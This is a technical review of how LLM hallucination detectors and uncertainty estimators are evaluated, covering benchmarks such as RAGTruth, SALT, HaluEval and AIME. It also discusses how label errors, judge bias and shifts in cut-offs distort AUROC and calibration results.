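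In 2025, ReDeEP was the leading detector on RAGTruth among those that read a model's internals. It measures how much the model attends to the document while copying from it, and how strongly the layers that hold learned knowledge change the next-word prediction. ReDeEP gives a response a higher hallucination score when attention is low and the changes are large, because this suggests that the model is relying on learned knowledge instead of the document.

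Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, compared ReDeEP with a rule that flags every data-to-text response and no others, without using the response's content. For Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP's two versions had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.75, and the rule had 0.71.

The rule works because 86% of that model's data-to-text responses contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. The gap was even wider in the test set, where the published results imply these counts:

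| Task | With hallucinations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 123 | 27 |
| Question answering | 52 | 98 |
| Summaries | 51 | 99 |

When a response with hallucinations is paired with one without, only the first is data-to-text in 48% of pairs, so the rule orders those pairs correctly. In 47% the rule gives both responses the same score, which counts as half, and in the remaining 5% it gets the order wrong. The AUROC is therefore 0.48 + 0.47/2, or about 0.71.

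Within a single task the rule is useless, because every response gets the same score. ReDeEP also did much worse there:

| Model that wrote the responses | Data-to-text | Question answering | Summaries | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

For all three models, the overall AUROC is higher than the AUROC on any single task. This is possible only because a detector can raise its overall AUROC by telling the tasks apart. Dubanowska and colleagues found that a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's activations recognised data-to-text prompts perfectly. They don't blame RAGTruth, which had reported results for each task separately.

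### From RAGTruth to Dolly and SQuAD

ReDeEP's score needs no training labels, but researchers tune its settings on labelled data. On Dolly, another set of answers based on documents, it had an AUROC of 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, its AUROC fell only from 0.75 to 0.72 when the settings were tuned on Dolly instead. This small drop is weak evidence of transfer, since task type alone can produce a high AUROC on RAGTruth.

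Dubanowska and colleagues also trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. When trained on all RAGTruth tasks, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.51, ReDeEP 0.52 and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier 0.55. Training only on question answering, the RAGTruth task most like SQuAD, did not help.

The linear probe's figure may be too low. The published numbers for the simpler probes look as if the researchers computed them from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. If so, a probe would get 0.50 even if it ordered the answers well, as long as all its scores fell on the same side of the threshold. The figures for ReDeEP and for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier do not have this pattern, so those two probably did order the answers badly.

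### A probe on a model that only reads

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports much better results on RAGTruth with a probe that reads the activations of a second model, the observer, instead of the model that wrote the response, as earlier probes did. The observer receives the document, the question and the finished response, and generates no text. The probe can therefore check text from commercial models whose internals are hidden.

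The detector averages the observer's middle-layer activations over the words of the response, compresses them to 512 numbers, and applies a linear probe fitted on 15,090 labelled responses. Its AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.88 and 0.89 with each of four observers.

The task-type rule would score about 0.72 on this mixture of responses, by the same arithmetic as before. But the probe also works within each task, with an AUROC of 0.86–0.88 on data-to-text, 0.86–0.87 on question answering and 0.77–0.84 on summaries. For the largest observer, the AUROC averaged 0.86 over the three tasks and was 0.89 for all responses together, so differences between tasks add only a little. Response length does not explain the result either, since the AUROC was still 0.88 among responses of similar length.

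The observer's activations contained more information than its own verdicts did. When the researchers asked each observer whether any part of the response lacked support, the AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.73. They tried only one wording of the question, so better prompts might narrow the gap. On the same responses, MiniCheck had an AUROC of 0.66 overall and 0.49–0.61 within single tasks. MiniCheck was designed for single sentences, which may have put it at a disadvantage with whole responses, but its good average on ten datasets did not extend to this one.

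The contrast with the 2025 probes may come partly from how the researchers extracted the signal. Dubanowska and colleagues used the activations at the last word. In a smaller experiment by Rathmayr and colleagues, averaging over the response gave an AUROC about 0.10 higher than the best result from the second-to-last word. Their probe also memorised its training data without compression or stronger regularisation. For the largest observer, its AUROC was nearly 1.00 on the training data and 0.80 on the test set.

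### New generators and new kinds of text

The probe's training data includes responses from all six models that wrote the test responses. To see whether the probe depends on this overlap, Rathmayr and colleagues left one model at a time out of training and tested the probe on that model's responses. All six models respond to each document in RAGTruth, so in one version they also kept the test documents out of training. The average AUROC changed by 0.003, and they estimated that testing on a model absent from training would lower AUROC by no more than about 0.02.

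A new dataset was harder. They applied the same probes, without further training, to HaluEval:

| Task | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.86–0.87 | 0.84–0.94 |
| Summaries | 0.77–0.84 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Dialogue | not included | 0.68–0.80 |

The weak result on dialogue could be due to the lack of dialogue in the training data, but RAGTruth does include summaries, and the AUROC on them still fell by 0.10–0.17. The cause is hard to isolate because HaluEval has different texts and labels from RAGTruth, and its errors were planted. The good result on question answering may mean that those planted errors are easy to spot. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test on a second dataset of natural errors, or on SQuAD or Dolly, where the earlier detectors had failed.

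Goyal and Durrett had found a similar pattern with summarisers. When they trained a detector on XSum summaries from some systems and tested it on another, balanced accuracy changed by less than three points in either direction. Moving from XSum to CNN and Daily Mail articles reduced it to 56%. In both studies, labels collected from one model's output were useful for another model doing the same task, and changing the text hurt performance more than changing the model.

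Even on a familiar task, the scores need adjusting when errors become rarer. Only about 10% of the responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 contained hallucinations, compared with 35% overall. The probe still ranked these responses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82, but its F1 score at the default threshold of 0.5 fell from 0.76 to 0.40. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

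Text from a newer generator may also be harder to check, as the detectors' decline on newer summarisers in AggreFact suggests. The models that Rathmayr and colleagues left out and the ones they kept all date from 2023, so their bound of 0.02 may not hold for a current model that makes fewer and subtler mistakes.

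## Whether the best method on generated puzzles stays the best

The detectors in the previous section depended on people to label errors in natural text, which is slow and leaves some labels wrong. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) avoid human labels with SALT, their benchmark of computer-generated puzzles. Each puzzle has one exact answer, which may be dozens of words or numbers long, so a program can mark every part of a model's answer as right or wrong. They used SALT to compare confidence scores on over 50 language models, then checked whether the scores ranked in the same order on two established exams.

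### Marking a long answer part by part

| Task | What the model has to write | Puzzles | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | The complement of each letter in a strand | 300 | 28,972 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of a large matrix | 300 | 8,618 |
| First-order logic | The truth value of every variable that follows from some formulas | 400 | 8,410 |
| Words collection | All words of one category in a passage, in order | 300 | 6,000 |
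| Code | The output of a Python function | 148 | 1,934 |
| Matrix multiplication | Every entry of the product | 300 | 863 |

An atom is the smallest part of an answer that means something by itself, such as one entry of a matrix. If the correct entry is 135, then 13 and −135 are both wrong. Amit and colleagues also score whole lines, such as a row of the matrix. The averages weight every task equally, however many atoms it has.

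The marking can be harsh because it compares atoms by position. In DNA translation, A becomes T, C becomes G, and the reverse, so the strand ACGTACGT should become TGCATGCA. A model that skips the third letter writes TGATGCA. The first two letters match, but the other five count as errors because they are in the wrong place, even though the model translated each correctly. When Amit and colleagues lined up the matching atoms before marking, accuracy rose, especially in first-order logic. They kept the strict version for their main results because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix often does as much harm as an incorrect one.

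The labels are therefore exact, but they don't always show whether a model had good reason to be confident. This probably makes confidence scores for atoms look somewhat worse than they are.

### Ranking within one answer and across answers

AUROC depends on which outputs are compared. Suppose a model answers an easy puzzle and a hard one, each with four atoms. It gets three easy atoms and one hard atom right, and gives every easy atom a confidence of 0.9 and every hard atom 0.4. Within each answer, every right-wrong pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score can't help anyone find the mistakes. Pooling the two answers gives 16 right-wrong pairs, of which nine are in the correct order, one is in the wrong order and six are tied, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

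Amit and colleagues report both within-answer and pooled results. Within a single answer, the AUROC for atoms was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models, often little better than chance. In the pooled comparison, the scores were significantly better at ranking lines than atoms (p = 7.5 × 10⁻⁹), while calibration differed much less between the two levels. Deciding which number in a matrix to recheck requires ranking within one answer, where the scores were weakest.

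Pooled figures look better partly because errors cluster. Some answers are wrong almost throughout, so a score that separates those answers from the rest can have a high pooled AUROC without locating individual mistakes within an answer. When 15% of the earlier atoms in an answer were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. To test whether early errors cause later ones, the researchers edited models' own DNA translations, replacing right letters with wrong ones or wrong letters with right ones, and had the model write the next letter again. Planting errors lowered the chance of a correct letter by at least twice as much as fixing errors raised it, even though the correct letter depends only on the original strand.

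Line length may also help the scores rank lines. The score that ranked best on SALT sums the token log probabilities, so every extra token lowers it, and a longer line has more atoms that can be wrong. The sum could therefore rank lines better than chance even if the model's confidence in individual atoms carried no information.

### Reasoning and confidence ranking

Many current models reason at length before they answer. Amit and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions of the same size and architecture trained to reason, and also tested ordinary models prompted to think step by step. They report that reasoning improved accuracy by 78.2% and calibration by 60.8%, but lowered AUROC by 23.3%.

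These are relative changes, and a 23.3% drop does not look typical. A breakdown in the same paper gives median falls in AUROC of about 2% for the prompt, 5% for trained reasoning and 11.6% for both together. For a model with an AUROC of 0.75, a fall of 23.3% would leave 0.58, while 5% would leave 0.71. The median improvement in ECE from trained reasoning was also smaller, at about 16%. The direction of the changes is consistent across these figures, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

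Reasoning models had an ECE 0.082 lower than ordinary ones, and a statistical analysis attributed the whole difference to their higher accuracy. At equal accuracy, the two kinds of model were about equally well calibrated. Confidence had been too high, so higher accuracy narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

AUROC may be lower because SALT's scores use only the tokens of the final answer. Once a model has worked out a number in its reasoning, it only has to copy it, and it may copy a wrong number as confidently as a right one. Scores that also use the reasoning, such as Braun and colleagues' U-Space score, might lose less AUROC. Another possible cause is that reasoning removes the easy mistakes and leaves those that are hard to detect.

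### From SALT to AIME and MMLU-Pro

The comparison on SALT covers eight ways of combining token probabilities or entropies, plus P(True) and stated confidence. The token-based scores did better than the other two on both calibration and ranking. The sum of log-probabilities was best at ranking, and the highest single token probability was the best calibrated by a tiny margin.

SALT did not test probes or agreement among sampled answers, so its top-scoring method may not be the best available. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026), which covers 685,000 responses to science questions, found that only agreement among sampled answers was consistently well calibrated.

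To test whether the order of methods carries over, Amit and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. If a method's rank differs by d between two benchmarks and there are n methods, the correlation is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are the same, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The researchers applied it to the eight token-based scores, using two exams. AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They also checked whether SALT ranks the models in the same order as other benchmarks.

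| Benchmark compared with SALT | What is ranked | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Models by accuracy | 0.85 |
| MMLU-Pro | Models by accuracy | 0.84 |
| LLM Arena | Models by overall rating | 0.73 |
| AIME | Confidence scores by ECE, whole lines | 0.74 |
| AIME | Confidence scores by AUROC, whole lines | 0.68 |
| MMLU-Pro | Confidence scores | weak |

Mostly the same models are therefore most accurate on SALT and MMLU-Pro, but the best confidence score differs between the two. A benchmark can be useful for comparing models' abilities and still be a poor guide to uncertainty estimators.

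The best method could change even with correlations as high as those for AIME. Suppose the top score of eight on SALT fell to fifth place on AIME while the others kept their order. The Spearman correlation would still be 0.76, higher than either figure for AIME. Two of the eight scores are perplexity and its logarithm, which always order outputs identically and so have the same AUROC on every benchmark. This makes the AUROC orders look slightly more alike than they would with eight distinct methods. The agreement also depended heavily on how the researchers converted scores into probabilities.

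The weak result for MMLU-Pro may also provide little evidence about the methods. A single-letter answer is usually a single token. The average, median, maximum and sum then all depend on that token's probability, so they put the answers in the same order. Small rounding or conversion differences could decide which score comes first, and such a ranking of the scores would not match the one on SALT.

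Both exams have fixed answers, so the test shows only how well a ranking of methods carries over from one controlled task to another. LLM Arena, where people vote on which of two replies is better, is the only open-ended benchmark in the table, and it ranks models rather than confidence scores. Nobody has compared SALT's ranking of methods with one from open-ended text. *UncLE* (2025) pairs short questions with long ones about the same facts, in five domains that include biographies and films, and provides a correct answer for each fact. Researchers could use it to check whether the best method for a fact stated alone is also the best when the fact appears in a long reply.

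### How random label errors lower AUROC

Estimators may do worse on natural text because the labels there are worse, even if the estimators work just as well as on puzzles. The formula for random label errors from the first section is easy to derive when half of the outputs are right. Suppose a judge flips each label with probability e, whatever the uncertainty score, and let A be the true AUROC. Take one output that the judge marked right and one that it marked wrong:

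- Both labels are correct with probability (1 − e)², and the score orders the pair correctly with probability A.
- Both labels are flipped with probability e², so the pair is really the other way round and the score agrees with the labels with probability 1 − A.
- Exactly one label is flipped with probability 2e(1 − e). The two outputs are then both right or both wrong, and the score agrees with the labels half the time.

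Adding these up gives

observed AUROC = (1 − e)²A + e²(1 − A) + e(1 − e) = e + (1 − 2e)A.

At an error rate of e = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.78. The loss is e(2A − 1), where A is the true AUROC, so it is largest for the best methods and zero for a method that does no better than chance (A = 0.5). Amit and colleagues derive the same loss and point out that a perfect method would score only 0.90 at this error rate. Differences between methods are also multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the best method is harder to identify.

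The formula also gives the error rate needed to explain a drop. The table shows this rate for three results from earlier sections, assuming balanced classes and perfect original labels. Accuracy follows the same formula as AUROC when the classes are balanced.

| Result | Before | After | Flipped labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of detectors trained on planted errors, then tested on real XSum summaries | 0.95 | 0.53 | 47% |
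| AUROC of token entropy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, trivia to long answers | 0.94 | 0.74 | 23% |
| AUROC of semantic entropy for Gemma-3-12B, one right answer to several | 0.804 | 0.738 | 11% |

Label errors can't explain the first drop, because people labelled those summaries, and their labels would have to be almost random to cause it. Label errors can't explain the third drop either, because the judge's labels matched a human annotator's on at least 98% of a sample.

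Labelling errors could explain most of the drop in AUROC from 0.94 to the 0.74 that Obeso and colleagues reported. Their labelling pipeline for long answers caught 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged details. With equal numbers of true and false details, random labelling errors at these rates would lower an AUROC of 0.94 to about 0.79.

However, random errors at those rates would limit a perfect detector to about 0.82. Obeso and colleagues' linear probes reached 0.85 and 0.87, and their best probe reached 0.90, all above that limit. The pipeline may label natural text more accurately than these rates suggest, in which case label errors explain less of the drop in token entropy's performance. The probes may also partly reproduce the pipeline's mistakes, because they learned from its labels. Some of their advantage over token entropy would then come from matching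 incorrect labels.

Random errors do more harm when a model is rarely wrong. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* derives the effect for any mix of right and wrong answers. If a is the share of answers marked right that are really wrong, and b the share marked wrong that are really right, then

observed AUROC = (a + b)/2 + (1 − a − b)A.

On questions with several right answers, the judge in Goloburda and colleagues' study marked 44 of GPT-4.1's 539 answers wrong. If 2% of all verdicts were random mistakes, about 10 of those 44 answers would really be right, and a true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured as 0.77. The same error rate would have lowered the measured AUROC even more on single-answer questions, where the judge marked only 28 answers wrong. Random mistakes at that rate therefore can't explain why most methods did worse on the questions with several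 answers. But as models make fewer errors, tests of uncertainty estimators will need more accurate labels.

### When label errors raise a score

All of this assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score. If they are related, they can make a useless method look good. Suppose a score uses only length and treats short answers as more certain. Of 100 answers, 50 are short and 50 are long, and half of each group are right, so the true AUROC is 0.5. If the judge wrongly rejects ten of the long right answers, 10% of its labels are wrong and the AUROC rises to 0.60. If it rejects all 25, the AUROC is 0.83. Random errors, however many, would have left it at 0.5.

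ROUGE-L, a common automatic judge, makes mistakes of this kind. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, then computes an F1 score from the fraction of the answer that sequence makes up (precision) and the fraction of the reference it makes up (recall). If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2/7, or 0.29. This correct answer counts as wrong under a common threshold of 0.3. The longer answer also tends to have a lower total probability. If every word has a probability of 0.9, the total is 0.9 for one word and 0.53 for six. Sequence probability therefore appears to detect an error, even though the answer is correct.

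*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* tested eight estimators with seven automatic judges, on four models and four datasets. The estimators' ranking depended on the judge. Answer length alone competed well with the proper estimators when the judge compared words or overall similarity, but came last when the judge was a language model. On 450 answers that people had also marked, the language-model judges agreed most closely with the human marks.

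*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-scored six estimators on three sets of short questions, first with ROUGE-L and then with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table gives AUROCs for five of these estimators, for Mistral-7B on questions people typed into Google. Effective rank and EigenScore both measure how spread out a model's activations are.

| Estimator | ROUGE-L labels | Language-model labels |
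|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but that is the difference divided by the lower value. Relative to the original 0.852, the drop is 31%, which is still large. Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first.

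Random errors in the ROUGE labels would have pushed these figures towards 0.5, so they can't explain why the figures are so high, but errors linked to answer length can. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.89 for Mistral, and effective rank's was 0.80. When the researchers repeated the sentences in each answer four times, which added no information, an AUROC based on ROUGE-L rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

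The bias can also lower an estimator's score. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia, perplexity scored 0.733 with ROUGE-L and 0.789 with the language-model judge. The direction of the bias depends on how each model's confidence varies with length.

GPT-4o-mini, the judge in this study, also made mistakes. Three people marked 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include many on which GPT-4o-mini and ROUGE-L disagreed. They agreed that the answer was wrong in 40% of the cases ROUGE-L had marked wrong and 74% of those GPT-4o-mini had marked wrong, so about a quarter of the answers GPT-4o-mini marked wrong were correct. That share is probably lower on ordinary answers, since this sample favoured difficult cases.

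Length can also be a real sign of error. With labels from GPT-4o-mini, the average length of ten sampled answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.71 for Mistral and 0.72 for Llama, compared with 0.73 and 0.77 for semantic entropy. Using a better judge therefore doesn't show whether an estimator does anything beyond measuring length. Comparing answers of similar length, as Braun and colleagues did, tests this more directly.

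### Averaging several judges

A language-model judge may label the same answer differently when the prompt, the model or the random choice of tokens changes. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* proposes computing an estimator's AUROC with each of several judges' labels and averaging the results. With one judge, the AUROC could have a standard deviation of 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

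Averaging across judges also makes it harder to choose a judge that favours a particular method. The researchers searched for the judge and settings that made each estimator look best. An estimator that uses only the least probable token in an answer was among the top three in 12.5% of comparisons with averaged judges, but in 50% with the most favourable judge. For perplexity, the share rose from 12.5% to 44%. A paper that tries several judges and reports only one could therefore make a method look better without improving it.

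But averaging can't remove mistakes that all the judges share. The same researchers tested this on COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with strict requirements that many different texts can satisfy and a program can check exactly. Most judges ranked the estimators differently from the program because they compared each text with a reference that could have an entirely different meaning. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, gave a ranking related to the program's. Open-ended requests also have many good answers, but usually no program can reveal the judges' shared mistakes.

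No one method was best across tasks with exact checking either. The researchers compared estimators on COLLIE and on programming problems, where tests are used to check whether the code works. EigenScore and the total probability of the answer did well on code, while P(True) did not stand out on any task. The total probability is essentially the sum of log-probabilities that ranked best on SALT, so that result has some support from another benchmark. But since the order of methods changes between tasks even when the labels are exact, label errors can't be the only reason it changes on natural text.

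## Thresholds and prompts under realistic conditions

Most comparisons so far use AUROC, but a working detector also needs a cut-off, the score above which it flags an answer. If scores are generally higher or lower on new text, the old cut-off can flag far too many answers or far too few, even when the AUROC is as good as before.

### A cut-off chosen on other data

Suppose a detector gives these uncertainty scores to eight answers on familiar text and eight on new text:

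| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar text | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 |
| New text | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 | 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 |

The new scores are the old ones plus 0.6. In both sets, 15 of the 16 right-wrong pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.94. On the familiar text, a cut-off of 0.9 flags three of the four wrong answers and one right one. On the new text, it flags all four wrong answers and three right ones, so a reviewer has to read seven of the eight answers. If the scores had halved instead, the same cut-off would flag nothing. A cut-off of 1.5 would restore the old result on the new text, but finding that cut-off requires labelled answers from there. A team could flag the highest-scoring half without labels, but that works only if errors are about as common as before.

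Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured this problem for 19 methods on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Seven use token probabilities, seven use agreement among samples, three use the model's internals and two ask the model about its own answer. For every target from 0 to 100%, the researchers set the cut-off that caught that share of wrong answers on 500 labelled questions, then measured the share it caught on 1,000 others. The table gives the average gap between the two shares for Llama-3-8B, with trivia always as the test set. If the cut-off catches every error whatever the target, the average gap is 0.5, the worst possible.

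| Method | Cut-off from trivia | From questions typed into Google | From school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| EigenScore | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |

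Eccentricity measures how scattered the sampled answers are, and MARS weights each token by its importance to the answer. These two and semantic entropy had gaps below 0.10 in every test on both models. P(True) did as well as semantic entropy with cut-offs from trivia, but its gap was more than three times semantic entropy's with cut-offs from mathematics. The gap reflects only the wrong answers caught, so it doesn't show how many right answers a misplaced cut-off flags.

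Bakman and colleagues report that most methods had a gap below 0.05 when the cut-off came from the same dataset. This is true for Llama, but only one of 16 methods had a gap that small for GPT-4o-mini on trivia. GPT-4o-mini is the stronger model and makes fewer mistakes, so 500 questions may produce too few mistakes to set a cut-off precisely.

Training on both kinds of data doesn't solve the problem either. LARS, a small network that reads the question, the answer and the answer's token probabilities, was trained on 18,000 labelled answers from all three datasets. On GPT-4o-mini's mathematics answers, its gap was 0.025 with cut-offs set on mathematics and 0.395 with cut-offs set on trivia.

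Stated confidence had a large gap for Llama even when the data didn't change, probably because models use so few different values. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, GPT-4o mini rated its confidence 9 out of 10 for 84% of its answers. Any cut-off therefore flags either at most 16% of the answers or at least 84%. Across the models in that study, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was at most 0.124.

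A change in the model's error rate can matter more than the choice of method. *HalluScan* (2026) chose cut-offs in one domain to maximise the F1 score and applied them in others. F1 was 0.82–0.85 when the cut-offs moved between domains with many hallucinations, but 0.06 when they moved to commonsense questions. Hallucination rates were 93% on scientific questions and 2.5% on commonsense ones, so flagging every answer would give F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.05. The reported scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the detectors work.

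Cut-offs set on one dataset sometimes work on another. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set them on LongFact, a collection of long factual answers on many subjects, and applied them to biographies. The error rate among accepted content stayed broadly near its target, especially when the target was low. Both datasets consist of long factual text, so this was a much smaller change than going from mathematics to trivia.

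### Typos, chat history and longer answers

Benchmarks usually give the model one clean question at a time. Bakman and colleagues also tried messier prompts and measured the effect with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). One or two random typos made little difference to most methods. Placing three earlier questions and answers before the new one also made little difference, except to a score based on the model's attention. On mathematics with GPT-4o-mini, earlier questions of the same kind improved the methods based on token probabilities.

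Text added to the prompt to mislead the estimators reduced their performance on several datasets. Methods based on token probabilities lost the most performance on GPT-4o-mini, while those based on agreement among samples were more resistant. A detector that tolerates accidental noise may therefore still fail when a prompt is deliberately written to mislead it.

For long answers, the researchers split the text into claims and compared three ways of scoring each one. They scored the claim as a reply to the original request, scored it as a reply to a new question written to fit it, or had the model answer that new question and checked whether its answer matched the claim. The third way, which resembles Farquhar and colleagues' method for biographies, generally worked best, and averaging over five questions per claim helped further. The methods did better on biographies than on LongFact, which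 covers a wider range of subjects, and clearly worse on both than on trivia, although the tests used only 50 requests from each dataset.

Combining all 19 scores gave mixed results. The table shows the PRR after the researchers used 100 labelled answers to put the scores on a common scale.

| | Trivia, Llama | Trivia, GPT-4o-mini | Mathematics, Llama | Mathematics, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
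| Best single method | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Plain average of normalised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Simple averaging beat the best single method in only one of these four cases, although Bakman and colleagues describe it as very effective. The linear model never did worse than the best single method. A developer who doesn't know in advance which method is best might still prefer a combination.

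### Instruction-following in two versions

In *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built a controlled and a realistic version of the same test. A typical prompt asks for a short résumé for a refinery operator that includes the keywords "friends" and "Hanson". The estimator has to predict whether a response follows the instruction, regardless of how good the résumé is. Semantic entropy is a poor fit for this task because two responses can mean different things and both follow the instruction.

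In the controlled version, GPT-4 wrote responses of similar length that followed the instruction, ignored it completely, or missed a detail, such as one of the two keywords. The realistic version uses responses from five language models, with natural differences in length. Both versions include only responses that GPT-4 rated highly for general quality. The table averages the AUROC over four small models, none newer than 2024.

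| Method | Controlled, obvious errors | Controlled, subtle errors | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Stated confidence | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Normalised P(True) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Perplexity | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Token entropy | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| P(True) | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Sequence probability | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The probe ranked first on both obvious errors and realistic responses. Normalised P(True), which divides the probability of "follows" by the combined probability of both options, ranked third on both. Stated confidence fell from second on obvious errors to fourth on realistic responses, while sequence probability rose from last to second. The rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.3.

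Sequence probability did better on natural responses because the wrong ones tended to be longer, which lowers their total probability. The controlled version removed this difference in length, and the method lost its advantage. But the pattern isn't dependable, because for some instructions, such as those about keywords, correct responses were often longer.

Stated confidence may also have done badly on natural responses because it was influenced by writing quality. On the original test set, Llama-2-7B gave an average confidence of 7.4 out of 9 to well-written responses that broke the instruction and 7.0 to poorly written responses that followed it.

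Heo and colleagues call normalised P(True) reliable on both obvious errors and realistic responses, but a score of 0.53 is too close to chance to be useful. The probes' result is more impressive, though they learned from labelled examples, which the other methods did not have. The researchers appear to have fitted the probes separately on each version. If so, the models' activations held useful information in both, but nobody tested whether a probe fitted on the controlled responses works on the realistic ones. All the models judged text written by other models, so the scores measure how well they recognise an error more than how uncertain they are when writing.

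### Scores that change direction

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, call such instability "proxy failure". Most scores describe how a model behaves, and that behaviour goes with correctness in some settings and not in others. If p is the share of right answers and I is the mutual information between the score and correctness, in nats, then

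|AUROC − ½| ≤ √(I / (2p(1 − p))).

When half the answers are right and the score carries 0.01 nats of information about correctness, the AUROC can't exceed 0.64. This limit can't be calculated for a new setting in advance, because measuring the information requires labelled answers from that setting.

In experiments on ten uncertainty scores, the same score could be useful for one model and misleading for another. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.83 for Ministral-3-8B and 0.30 for Qwen-3-4B. For Qwen on ordinary trivia, perplexity did better than P(True) (0.74 versus 0.63), but choosing perplexity on that basis would have worked badly on PopQA, where P(True) reached 0.84.

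Low information can't explain the most extreme results. An AUROC of 0.30 is well below chance, so by the formula the score must carry information, but it tends to rank answers in the wrong order. For Gemma-2-9B on PopQA, a score based on how activations change from layer to layer had an AUROC of 0.18. After Srey and colleagues used labelled answers to convert the scores into probabilities, the AUROC was 0.82, almost exactly what reversing the ranking would give.

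Differences in implementation probably account for some of the instability. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.50 for Qwen-3-4B on trivia, while Ou and colleagues measured 0.70 for a smaller model of the same family on the same dataset. They also found that the AUROC fell to 0.46 on school mathematics, but that figure is imprecise because the model got only about 2% of those problems right when it answered without reasoning.

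The conversion, which Srey and colleagues call truth anchoring, is a small neural network that takes only the raw score as input. The table shows the average ECE for Ministral-3-8B for each source of labels.

| Labels from | Tested on TriviaQA | On SciQ (science) | On PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| SciQ | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| PopQA | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

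Labels from another dataset removed less than half of the calibration error on average, compared with more than two thirds for labels from the same dataset. But a low ECE doesn't show that the network learned to recognise errors. When the researchers corrupted half of the TriviaQA labels, the ECE fell by 0.23, more than the 0.17 with clean labels. The network may just have reported a confidence near the model's overall accuracy, like the constant scorer in the quiz.

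All these datasets have short, checkable answers. Srey and colleagues advise against using truth anchoring on open-ended tasks, where it could present biased or subjective text as confident.

In a broader comparison, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) also found no method that works everywhere. They tested 24 methods that need only a model's outputs, on four models and four dataset settings. When questions came with a list of options, methods that used the list did better. Without a list, comparing several candidate answers generally worked well, as did combining different kinds of signal.

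### Medical questions

Some of the tests closest to practice come from medicine. In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 1,644 questions from a private collection for the British specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology. They rewrote multiple-choice questions as short-answer ones and had the model answer each question ten times. It got about half of them right.

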